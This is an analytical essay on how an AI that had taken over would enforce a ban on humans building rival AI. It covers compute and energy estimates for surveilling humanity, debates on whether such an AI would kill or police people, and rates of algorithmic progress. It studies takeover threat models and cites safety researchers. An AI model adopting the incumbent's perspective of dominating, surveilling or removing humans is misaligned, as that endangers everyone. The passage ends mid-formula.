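# What it would take to stop humans building rival AI as the cost of building falls

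## What a ban on human AI development would have to stop

An *AI incumbent* is an established AI system, or a group of them, with enough power to impose rules on humans. None exists today. In the scenario under study, one does, and humans have survived its rise in large numbers. They run farms, factories, banks and hospitals, all of which use computers. Some also know how to build AI and might build another. The incumbent would have a reason to object, because a humanity that has produced one superintelligence may produce a second, which could cause trouble for the first (Soares, *But why would the AI kill us?*, 2023).

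A *builder* is a person, firm or state that tries to create a new AI outside the incumbents' control. Stopping builders may be fairly easy while creating an AI takes a hall full of chips that only a few companies can afford. It gets harder as better methods and cheaper machines allow smaller groups to create one. The burden that enforcement would then place on the incumbents who carry it out and the humans who live under it depends in large part on what a builder cannot do without.

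### What a builder needs

Building an AI model from scratch takes chips, electricity to run them, algorithms (the methods and code of training), training data, and people who can make all this work together. Starting from an existing model reduces the need for nearly all of these. For any given input, an enforcer may be able to detect its use, and so learn that someone is building, or to withhold it, or neither.

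Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, rated the main inputs and the resulting trained model on both counts. Their ratings are judgements, not measurements, of what human policymakers can do. They did not rate electricity separately, so its entry below is a rough addition to their list.

| Input | Can an enforcer see it? | Can an enforcer withhold it? |
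|---|---|---|
| Chips | High | High |
| Electricity | High for large sites, low for small ones | High for a large new connection, low for ordinary supply |
| Data | Low | Medium |
| Algorithms | Low | Low |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium |
| An existing model | Low | Medium |

Chips are a good target for control because they are physical objects. While one person is using a chip's computing power, nobody else can use it, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. Advanced chips also come from very few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

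Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. NVIDIA lists a maximum draw of 700 watts for its H100, the data-centre chip usually used as a yardstick in this field. Sastry and colleagues put a complete eight-chip machine at 10.2 kilowatts, and a cluster of 20,000 chips at more than 25 megawatts before cooling. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a chapter in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes the traces such sites leave: transmission lines, waste heat, and large buildings visible to satellites. A bunker running 10,000 chips on its own generators would still need about one tank truck of diesel a day.

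All of that concerns big sites. Two eight-chip machines draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly what sixteen American homes use and not unusual for a small business. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt to frontier AI. They expect inspectors to find clusters of 100,000 chips easily and clusters of 10,000 without much trouble. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may become quite difficult to find. So the "high" in the table's first row applies to AI development at its present scale, and would fall as the necessary scale came down.

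Algorithms and data are information, which costs almost nothing to copy. An owner can keep a dataset or a method secret, but publishing it more or less ends anyone's control over it. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Skilled people are easier to control than information because they are fairly scarce at present, but their skill is hard to measure from outside. Sastry and colleagues add that privacy and freedom of association rightly limit what a government may do to control them, though an AI incumbent might not accept that limit.

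A ban would be difficult to enforce on models that already exist. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them has the model. A model whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run is called an *open-weight model*. Barnett (2026) reports in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett also calls the verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem, because ordinary training already spreads copies over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Incumbents that came to power after years of open releases would therefore face builders who already had a model to start from. They could try to stop people from improving those models, but stopping people from having them looks close to hopeless.

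### Measuring the size of the job

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in *FLOP* (floating-point operations). *FLOP/s* measures the speed of hardware in operations per second. An *H100-equivalent* is computing power equal to that of one H100 chip, which Scher and colleagues set at 989 trillion FLOP/s. *Inference* means running a trained model.

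The *building threshold* is the least training compute a builder would need at a given date to create an AI that the incumbents would want to prevent. It is a technical fact, and nobody knows its value. A *compute limit* is a legal ceiling that lawmakers set on training compute or on unmonitored chips. If the limit is above the threshold, a builder can succeed without breaking any rule, but a limit far below the threshold bans a lot of harmless computing.

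Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. They therefore limit training compute instead, and set the ceiling low. An AI incumbent that understood training much better than people do could set the ceiling closer to the compute needed to reach a forbidden level of ability, which would leave humans more room. Whether any AI could make such predictions is an open question. The compute needed also depends on the builder's starting point, since further training of an existing model may reach a forbidden level with far fewer operations than training a new one.

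Turning FLOP into chips and days is a matter of division:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak rate per chip × share of the peak in use)

NVIDIA lists the H100's peak rate as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips numbers that are zero in a fixed pattern. Ordinary "dense" arithmetic runs at half the rate, which is why the draft treaty uses 989 trillion. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives the same two-to-one ratio for a related version of the chip, with 1,671 trillion FLOP/s with sparsity and 835 trillion without.

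Chips in a real training run also fall short of their peak speed, because they wait for one another and the run pauses now and then to save its progress. *MLSYSIM* (2026) reports that 16,384 H100s achieved 38 to 43 per cent of their peak when training Llama 3, a family of open-weight models from Meta. Forty per cent of the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s is about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per chip.

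Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, together deliver 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 18 days and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about five years. Scher and colleagues use these two amounts as the legal thresholds in their draft. They estimate 7.3 days and two years for the same chips, because they assume 50 per cent use and an 8-bit number format, which doubles the peak rate. They describe these assumptions as realistic but optimistic. The two sets of estimates differ by a factor of about 2.5, which is a fair indication of how precise such figures are.

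For comparison, Meta's 16,384 chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the sixteen chips fifteen years. A builder who wanted to perform 10²⁴ FLOP within three months would need about 320 chips.

The five-year margin is comfortable only while the building threshold stays at 10²⁴ FLOP or above. If the threshold fell to a tenth of that, the same sixteen chips would need six months, and at a hundredth they would need 18 days, without any change to the chips or the law.

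A cluster far too small to train a large AI model in any useful time can still be large enough to run it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own account, describes running the largest version of the model, with 405 billion parameters, on 16 chips in two machines. Meta trained it on about a thousand times as many. Running it takes two machines because the weights, at two bytes each, take up 810 gigabytes, and the eight H100s in one machine hold only 640.

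This difference gives an enforcer a reason to act early. Before training ends, the incumbents have to find a large cluster, or a small one that runs for a very long time, but afterwards they have to find a handful of chips, and files that anyone can copy. Barnett points out that a model able to automate AI research would make enforcement even harder, since it could speed up the search for better algorithms through inference alone.

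### Why the cost of building falls

The money that a builder needs falls for two reasons. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate them in a short formula:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars. The function fₕ, the price performance of hardware, turns dollars into operations. The function fₐ, algorithmic efficiency, turns operations into p, the performance of the finished model. Both functions improve over time.

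*Algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods and data, lowers the building threshold, which is measured in FLOP. Cheaper hardware lowers only the price of reaching that threshold. The two effects multiply, so if new methods halve the number of operations and new chips halve the price of each operation, the cost drops to a quarter.

Algorithmic progress and cheaper hardware would create different problems for an enforcer. Algorithmic progress makes an existing compute limit too high, because a run that stays under it can now produce a forbidden AI. The enforcer has to lower the limit and start looking for smaller clusters. Cheaper hardware increases the number of people who can afford to break the limit, but doesn't require changing it.

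Pilz and colleagues call the growing number of actors who can reach a given performance the *access effect*. The same improvements also have a *performance effect*: they give the actors with the most compute still better models, so leaders can stay ahead while others reach the leaders' earlier performance. The building threshold is defined by an AI that the incumbents would want to prevent. Stronger incumbents might stop worrying about a rival that would once have endangered them, and the threshold would then rise again. It would be unwise to rely on this too heavily, because Pilz and colleagues note that performance in some tasks has a ceiling, near which followers close the gap. In some fields, such as biotechnology, they add, attack may be so much easier than defence that even a superior model would struggle to protect against a weaker one.

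### Governments as the nearest evidence

No AI has enforced a ban of this kind, so the nearest substitute for a track record is what human governments have done about chips, dangerous research and each other's weapons, together with what researchers propose that governments do about AI. In all of these proposals, humans do the enforcing. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list about 400 research questions and describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, from a coordinated halt to mutual threats of sabotage. In all four, states would impose the restrictions.

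Some of this evidence applies unchanged to an AI enforcer, because a chip draws the same power no matter who is looking for it. Evidence about what enforcement costs and how much of it a society will tolerate applies less well, because an AI incumbent may differ from a government in its labour, its relations with other enforcers and its need for the human economy.

Enforcing a ban would take inspectors, and human inspectors are expensive. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, has to keep track of over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents for monitoring data centres. An AI incumbent could assign a copy of itself to watch each camera without tiring, but the copies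 would need chips. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen. A robot or a human working for the incumbents would also have to visit the buildings, since software cannot open a locked door.

A good part of the draft treaty exists because the United States and China do not trust each other. Inspectors from both countries must approve every training run above the lower line in person, and either side can refuse. A lone AI incumbent would have no rival to satisfy and could drop this part of the treaty. Several incumbents might also need much less of it if they shared the same aims or could reliably show one another what they intend. But incumbents that distrusted one another would be in much the same position as the two governments, and perhaps a worse one, since any of them might find a human builder useful against the rest.

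The enforcer's dependence on the human economy may matter most. Chips, skills and networks are *dual use*, meaning they serve both AI development and ordinary economic life. Governments avoid disrupting ordinary economic life partly because they depend on it. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100 chips unmonitored, partly because hardly any hobbyists or consumers own more, and would let existing AI services keep running. Barnett expects restraint to become politically harder as society comes to depend on AI.

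Incumbents that relied on human power stations, chip factories and repair crews would face a similar pressure, and the factories that supplied them could also supply someone building a rival AI. Incumbents with their own mines, factories and robots could take every advanced chip from humans and let humans bear the loss, unless they cared about human welfare for some other reason.

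## Arguments about whether policing humans would be cheap for advanced AI

An incumbent AI that needed nothing from the human economy would still have to do something about people who could build a rival. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that an AI with no concern for humans would kill them. Others who also fear an AI takeover think that a powerful AI could monitor everyone using almost none of its resources. Neither side has any data, and both reason from what a superintelligence might be able to do and how much energy it might control. Simple arithmetic can test parts of that reasoning.

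### Removal or monitoring

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks why an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy them. He answers mostly in terms of resources, since living things contain usable energy and the Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its output. Humans might also build a second superintelligence, which would give the AI a reason to destroy them even if it had no use for the energy.

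Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to remove people than to design all its infrastructure to withstand whatever they build next, or to monitor them everywhere and stop each attempt to build a competitor. He makes his case against monitoring only in a footnote, where he asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" He argues that the monitoring would have to catch every attempt while the people under it worked to subvert it.

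This claim is about which option is easier, not how hard either one is. Throwing out a houseplant is easier than watering it, yet many people water theirs. If monitoring took almost no resources, the difference in difficulty would determine the choice only for an AI with no preference about keeping humans around, but if monitoring took a great deal, even an AI that mildly preferred to keep them might give up on it. Soares accepts this limit and later added a line to the post clarifying that it concerns an AI with no such preference.

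Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky return to the subject in chapter 5 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they discuss what motive an AI would have for wiping humans out, whether humans would be worth trading with, and why an AI would not leave them alone. *Resources for Chapter 5*, the chapter's online supplement, repeatedly argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a small amount. If both are true, an AI would have no reason to monitor humans when removing them took fewer resources, even if monitoring took very few.

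### Christiano and Shulman on the cost

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under the post that Soares should give quantities. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans than by sparing them. The main drawback of sparing them would be delay, because the AI would have to keep the Earth livable while expanding its industry. Christiano put the delay at "more like a month than a year", which is very little compared with the billions of years such a civilisation could spend using the resources it collected.

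He treated security the same way, writing that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious inconvenience from humans well below one in a billion. He did not derive either number. He still gave roughly even odds that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, but he argued that the resources needed to restrain humans could not explain why a very powerful AI would kill them.

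Carl Shulman, who writes about the economics of advanced AI, agreed with Christiano and answered the footnote. He wrote that keeping several superintelligent AI police for every human would take few resources compared with the humans' own metabolism. The police could also run the place where the humans lived and control its technical infrastructure. Shulman added that an AI society would have the same secure machines and robots everywhere else, so guarding humans would only take more copies.

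A society of many AIs would probably have to guard its machines against misbehaving AIs anyway. Those defenses would provide most of what it needed against humans, so policing humans would take fewer additional resources than it first appears. The next reply to Shulman in the thread addressed his remarks on trade but not the resources needed for policing.

### The energy bill

A human body uses about 100 watts. If the incumbents used another 100 watts to watch each person, watching 8.2 billion people would take 0.82 terawatts. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* notes that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 100 watts would support five watchers per person if AI became as efficient as the brain. That fits Shulman's "multiple" police reasonably well, but nobody knows how much power a superintelligent watcher would use.

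An estimate based on present hardware is much higher. The pair of machines that runs Meta's largest Llama 3 model draws about 20.4 kilowatts, so one pair for every person would need 167 terawatts. But each person would not need a separate pair, because one pair can handle many requests at once. If each pair could follow 100 people, the total would fall to 1.7 terawatts, about twice the first estimate, although Llama 3 is far less capable than a superintelligent AI.

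Whether these amounts are large depends on how much energy the incumbents control. The table compares both estimates with four approximate totals.

| Energy the incumbents control | Total power | Watching everyone at 100 W each | Watching everyone at 20.4 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres in 2025 (485 TWh a year) | 0.055 TW | 15 times the total | 3,000 times the total |
| Present world energy use | 20 TW | 4% | 8 times the total |
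| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 174,000 TW | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ TW | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the total | 4 × 10⁻¹³ of the total |

Christiano's estimate holds only in the bottom row of the table. A civilisation that used the Sun's whole output could give every human a pair of today's machines with less than a trillionth of its energy. Even with all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the incumbents would use about five parts in a million of their energy on the 100-watt version, which is millions of times more than a trillionth. That share would fall to a trillionth only once they controlled about 0.2 per cent of the Sun's output, and they would have expanded into space long before then.

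The result is the same in money. Christiano says a trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year, which implies a world economy of about $100 trillion. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the 100 watts needed to watch one person would cost $88 a year, so a trillionth of today's economy would cover the electricity. Watching everybody would cost about $720 billion a year, or 0.7 per cent of the economy. A government might well pay that for its own survival, but it is a significant expense.

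Chips would cost more than electricity. If each pair of present-day machines followed 100 people, the incumbents would need 82 million pairs. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 a pair, the chips alone would cost about $41 trillion, compared with $1.5 trillion a year for power. Sensors and robots would add to this. The incumbents could otherwise use those chips for research to make themselves more capable.

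However, the incumbents would not have to watch everyone equally closely. If only one person in a thousand had the skill and equipment to build a dangerous AI, watching those people at 100 watts each would take 0.82 gigawatts, or 1.5 per cent of the power that data centres used in 2025. As building gets cheaper, more people would be worth watching, and the power needed could grow a thousandfold before the incumbents were watching everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a version of this arrangement run by human governments. Even with everyone watched, further falls in the cost of building would give each person more ways to do something forbidden.

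### How many builders would get through

None of these figures tells us how many builders the watchers would miss. Christiano's one-in-a-billion figure is a claim about results, and a large power supply does not guarantee them. While the risk is small, a simple formula approximates it:

chance of serious trouble ≈ N × m × h

Here N is the number of attempts to build a rival, m is the share the watchers miss, and h is the chance that a missed attempt leads to serious harm before the incumbents can stop it.

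Suppose people make 1,000 attempts while the ban lasts, and the watchers miss one in 1,000. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is then 63 per cent. If one missed attempt in ten led to serious harm, the watchers could miss no more than one attempt in 100 billion and meet Christiano's standard. No one has shown that any monitoring system could do this against people who were trying to evade it. As the threshold for building falls, this becomes harder, because the number of attempts (N) rises, and the share missed (m) probably rises too if smaller clusters are easier to hide.

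Extra watchers may help less than Shulman's figure of several police per human suggests. If two watchers each miss one attempt in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. But copies of a single AI would tend to miss the same attempts, and a builder who found a way to fool one might fool them all. The incumbents could use differently trained AIs as police, but they would then have to trust those AIs too.

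The watchers would also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, about 8,200 innocent people a day would face an inspection or something worse. An incumbent that cared little for humans would have no strong reason to reduce that number.

Christiano could still be right if h were extremely small. A new AI on a few hidden chips might be no threat to a civilisation with billions of times its resources, even if nobody noticed it for years. In that case, though, safety would come mostly from the incumbents' strength, and policing would add little.

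### Alternatives to a ban

An incumbent that could make h small enough would not need a ban, but Soares thinks the robust infrastructure this requires would be harder to build than removing humanity. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that a superintelligence should worry less about human-built rivals than about whether its own successors will share its goals, because it would be far better than humans at building superintelligences. Another commenter replied that it could have both problems at once. The first then conceded that human-built rivals might matter if AI progress levelled off soon after superintelligence, because the incumbents could not stay far ahead. Nobody knows whether progress would level off this way.

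The incumbents could also trade with humans, offering energy or goods in return for a promise not to build rivals. Soares expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner, and in a second footnote he suggests that it would act even earlier, to stop people from making other AIs. Some commenters objected that he assumes a single AI in charge of the world. They argued that if there were several, some might find humans worth dealing with, especially humans with their own AI tools. One reply was that several AIs could just as well divide everything among themselves and leave humans out of the negotiations.

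Trade would be more attractive to incumbents that still depended on human workers. They would still need to monitor people, because a single group that broke its promise could build a rival AI. But trade might make people more willing to report a neighbour who was building one.

The incumbents could also leave humans alone. Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the long-run resources of a civilisation that expected to spread through space. Keeping humans only as uploads (scanned minds that run on computers) might take a trillionth, though Greenblatt counts uploading people against their considered wishes as killing them. An incumbent could watch uploads very easily because it would own the computers they ran on, but humans left alone on an intact planet with their factories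 would be free to build whatever they liked.

A commenter on Soares's post proposed an intermediate option, in which the AI destroys human technology but spares the people, who are biologically much the same as they were 200,000 years ago and could not build a rival any time soon without modern tools. This amounts to a compute limit of zero. It would take few resources to enforce, because people would have to rebuild mines, power stations and chip factories before they could train anything, and an enforcer could see those from orbit. It would also be a catastrophe because, as the commenter pointed out, most people depend on a global supply chain to stay alive. The ban that takes the incumbents the fewest resources to enforce could easily be among the worst for humans, and an estimate of the energy the incumbents would use does not include that harm.

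### While the incumbents are still weak

Christiano and Shulman's argument works best for an AI civilisation that has already won and grown enormous, but the incumbents would have to start policing long before that. If their power supply started at what data centres used in 2025, it would have to double about four times just to equal the power needed to watch everyone at 100 watts each. Surveillance would take 1 per cent of the supply after ten or eleven doublings, and a trillionth after about 44. If the supply doubled every year, reaching these three levels would take about four, eleven and 44 years. If it doubled every month, reaching the last would take less than four years.

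Estimates of how fast an AI economy could grow are guesses. One commenter in the thread expected AI to go from doing 20 per cent of AI research to doing all of it in a little over three years, and to reach superintelligence less than six months after that. Another thought that limits on energy, capital, materials and robots would greatly slow progress. Both were mainly discussing how capable AI would become, and economic growth could lag behind because power stations may take longer to build than better software.

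Over this period, the incumbents' resources become much larger, but they also have many more people to watch. At the beginning they have few resources, but they may need to watch only a few well-equipped groups because building an AI is still expensive. They would be in the most trouble if the cost of building an AI fell faster than their own resources grew.

Christiano agrees that a weak AI might kill people for security. It might carry out threats to make humans back down, or find it hard to be sure that living humans were harmless. He thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is conflict between powerful AI systems. Finishing a few days sooner gains AI society as a whole very little, but it can win one competitor a much larger share. An AI in such a race would compare the chips it used to police humans with what its rivals were doing with theirs, and the eventual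 size of its civilisation would matter little.

Greenblatt makes a similar point in the Redwood Research notes. An AI that had taken over without complete dominance might make its hold on power more secure by killing most people, since they would still threaten it slightly. It might instead kill fewer people to keep human allies for a while. Leaving aside scenarios in which industrial expansion wipes out humanity, he guesses that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

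John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong, expects a more extreme outcome, either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He argues that humans would fight back unless they lost all their power almost instantly. If he is right, removing humans carries a risk that Soares's footnote leaves out. An AI too weak to monitor people reliably might also be too weak to kill them all safely, and a failed attempt would give the survivors a strong reason to build a rival.

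### Whether an AI would pay even a small price

Once the incumbents have enough resources, whether they police humans or remove them depends on what they want, which Christiano calls the real crux. He argues that when such a small share of their resources is at stake, even a slight preference for or against human survival will outweigh any gain in resources. Humans already spend more than a trillionth of what they have on protecting the environment and on respecting gods that most of them think do not exist.

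Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. He doubts that this would protect people alive now, because the AI might replace them with a version it liked better. He thinks that getting an AI to care in the right way, even slightly, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85 per cent. He thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves a roughly 70 per cent chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough. A reader who replied to him put the chance of the motive existing at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Neither can point to an observation that would settle the question, and the gap between their estimates is far wider than any uncertainty about energy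 in the bottom row of the table.

Greenblatt says one reason a small motive might fail is that people and organisations rarely do a good job on a very small priority unrelated to their other work. An AI might likewise never get round to sparing humans. But policing protects the incumbents themselves, so they would have a selfish reason to do it well. However, the same reason applies to removing humans, and an incumbent that wanted only to be safe would choose whichever method left it at less risk.

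## Measurements of how fast the cost of building AI is falling

Researchers have measured how much less training compute developers need each year to match an earlier model's level of capability. Estimates of this reduction range from about 1.6-fold to about 60-fold a year. Nobody can directly measure how fast the building threshold itself is falling, because nobody knows where it is.

Incumbents who wanted their compute limit to keep pace with the threshold would have to halve it about every 18 months at the lower of those two rates and every two months at the higher one.

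### How researchers estimate the rate

An estimate requires the training compute, capability and release date of many AI models. The simplest method is to choose one level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line to their training compute over time. The slope of the line is the yearly fall in the compute needed. The alternative is to fit one equation to all the models at once.

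Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used an equation simple enough to show the whole procedure:

C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability score and F is its training compute. The number k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb over a year, a developer who wants the same C can let k ln F fall by Δb. The compute needed then falls by a factor of

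exp(Δb ÷ k)

Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single capability scale, so that they could compare models that had not been tested on the same benchmarks. They estimated k from families of models that differed in compute but not in methods. Only three families, all from Meta, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

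A small change in k changes this result a lot. The Llama 2 family's k of 0.20 gives a fourfold fall, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives a twentyfold fall. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range runs from a factor of 1 (no fall) to a factor of 50.

### From threefold to sixtyfold

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measures capability by how well each model predicted the next word in standard texts. It starts from a known scaling law, in which prediction errors shrink as a model gets more parameters and more training data, and lets each parameter and each piece of data become more effective every year.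 Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so these two improvements together give a rate for compute. In the paper's preferred version, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The data end in 2023 and leave out *post-training*, the further training that developers use to make a finished text predictor more useful or teach it to reason at length. Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, also admits that the 2024 paper treated all developers as having equally good algorithms and data at any one date, which is clearly false. He discusses this in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Parker Whitfill had argued that true progress might be as much as nine times slower as a result. With updated data, the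 interval around the threefold estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimate. It uses the simpler method of drawing trend lines, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. The median fall across capability levels was 16-fold a year, while an average weighted towards the levels the author trusted most was 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

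"Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat what somebody else has already done. It is the right quantity to measure for a builder trying to reproduce an old model under a ban. However, each trend line passes through only a handful of models. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a 5¹²-fold fall per year, or about 240 million-fold. One of MIRI's own lines gives 30,000-fold. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, the author replied to such doubts by pointing to three capability levels that the disputed models did not affect, where the fall was still 16- to 26-fold.

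Other evidence is nearer the bottom of the range. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with the much later gpt-oss-20b, two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of compute. The later model scores far higher on a standard test of knowledge, and the size of the gap implies a two- to fivefold fall per year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures with halving times of six to eight months, or roughly a three- to fourfold fall per year, but one repeats the 2024 estimate and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

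Ho's own guess, counting all kinds of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

Part of the measured fall comes from *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute. A builder under a ban could still use old open-weight models as teachers, but this would help only up to the level those models had reached. Beyond that level, the builder would have no teacher, and the rates measured in an industry full of strong models might no longer apply.

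### Gains that depend on scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet Epoch AI notes that the two models do not look very different as algorithms, so much of that gain must come from something other than a steady stream of new ideas.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, took out known improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute each model then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold saving over the LSTM, the standard design before the transformer replaced it in 2017. Multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped.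 Even after adding other studies' estimates for things they had not tested, they could explain a saving of less than 100-fold at small scale, while the 2024 estimate implies about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes and found that the transformers' advantage grew with compute. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to the large runs of 2023, at about 10²² FLOP, gives an estimated 352-fold reduction in the compute needed from switching to transformers. A better balance between model size and data reduces it another 3.7-fold, and all other improvements 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year.

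That total comes from comparing a transformer with an enormous LSTM that nobody built. A builder would want to match a model that is already a transformer, and progress looks much smaller when measured against one. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only part of the network for each word. As developers spend more on these models each year, their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, but they remain only twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

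If that is right, the threshold may fall slowly for years and then drop suddenly when somebody finds another design as good as the transformer. An enforcer could not safely conclude from several quiet years that the threshold had stopped moving. But somebody would have to notice the new design first. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes improvements that pay off only at large scale, and Gundlach and colleagues think some might even look like failures in small experiments, so a compute limit would make such improvements hard to recognise.

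The experiments were small, however. In his Epoch AI essay, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and that the conclusions extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The study also covers no innovations after 2023 and includes no experiments on training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the recent progress.

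Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, collected one published training method and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed to reach the same test scores 12-fold over the period, while better methods cut it 3.7-fold. From the oldest pair of method and data to the newest, the compute needed fell 1.57-fold a year.

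They say this figure is low, partly because their runs were too small to show gains that depend on scale and because they left out text written by AI models or commissioned from experts. But they suspect that careful data selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad text. If so, better data selection would favour a builder with few chips, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer favours a builder with many.

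### Cheaper chips

The price of computing is falling more slowly, and researchers know the rate much better. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. In 2025 dollars, NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Epoch AI also finds that peak hardware speed for 16-bit arithmetic, regardless of price, is rising 36 per cent a year and doubling every 2.3 years.

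With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware improving 49 per cent a year, the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls about 4.5-fold a year. Over five years, better hardware would cut the cost by a factor of about 7, and better algorithms would cut it by a factor of 243.

Incumbents who took over the chip factories could stop the hardware trend. The builder would lose the factor of 7 from hardware but keep the factor of 243 from research, as long as that research continued.

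### One gaming card against a frontier run

Barnett argues that controls on computing power would probably stop working if, for example, a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A rough projection shows how far off that might be.

Suppose the incumbents want to prevent any AI as capable as one that a developer could train today with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is an assumed figure, chosen to be near the top of current practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs have now likely exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose also that a builder has one gaming card that keeps up 6.3 × 10¹³ useful FLOP/s, about a sixth of the working rate of an H100. Running all year, it performs 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the compute needed has to fall 250,000-fold before the card can do the job in a year:

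years = ln(250,000) ÷ ln(yearly fall)

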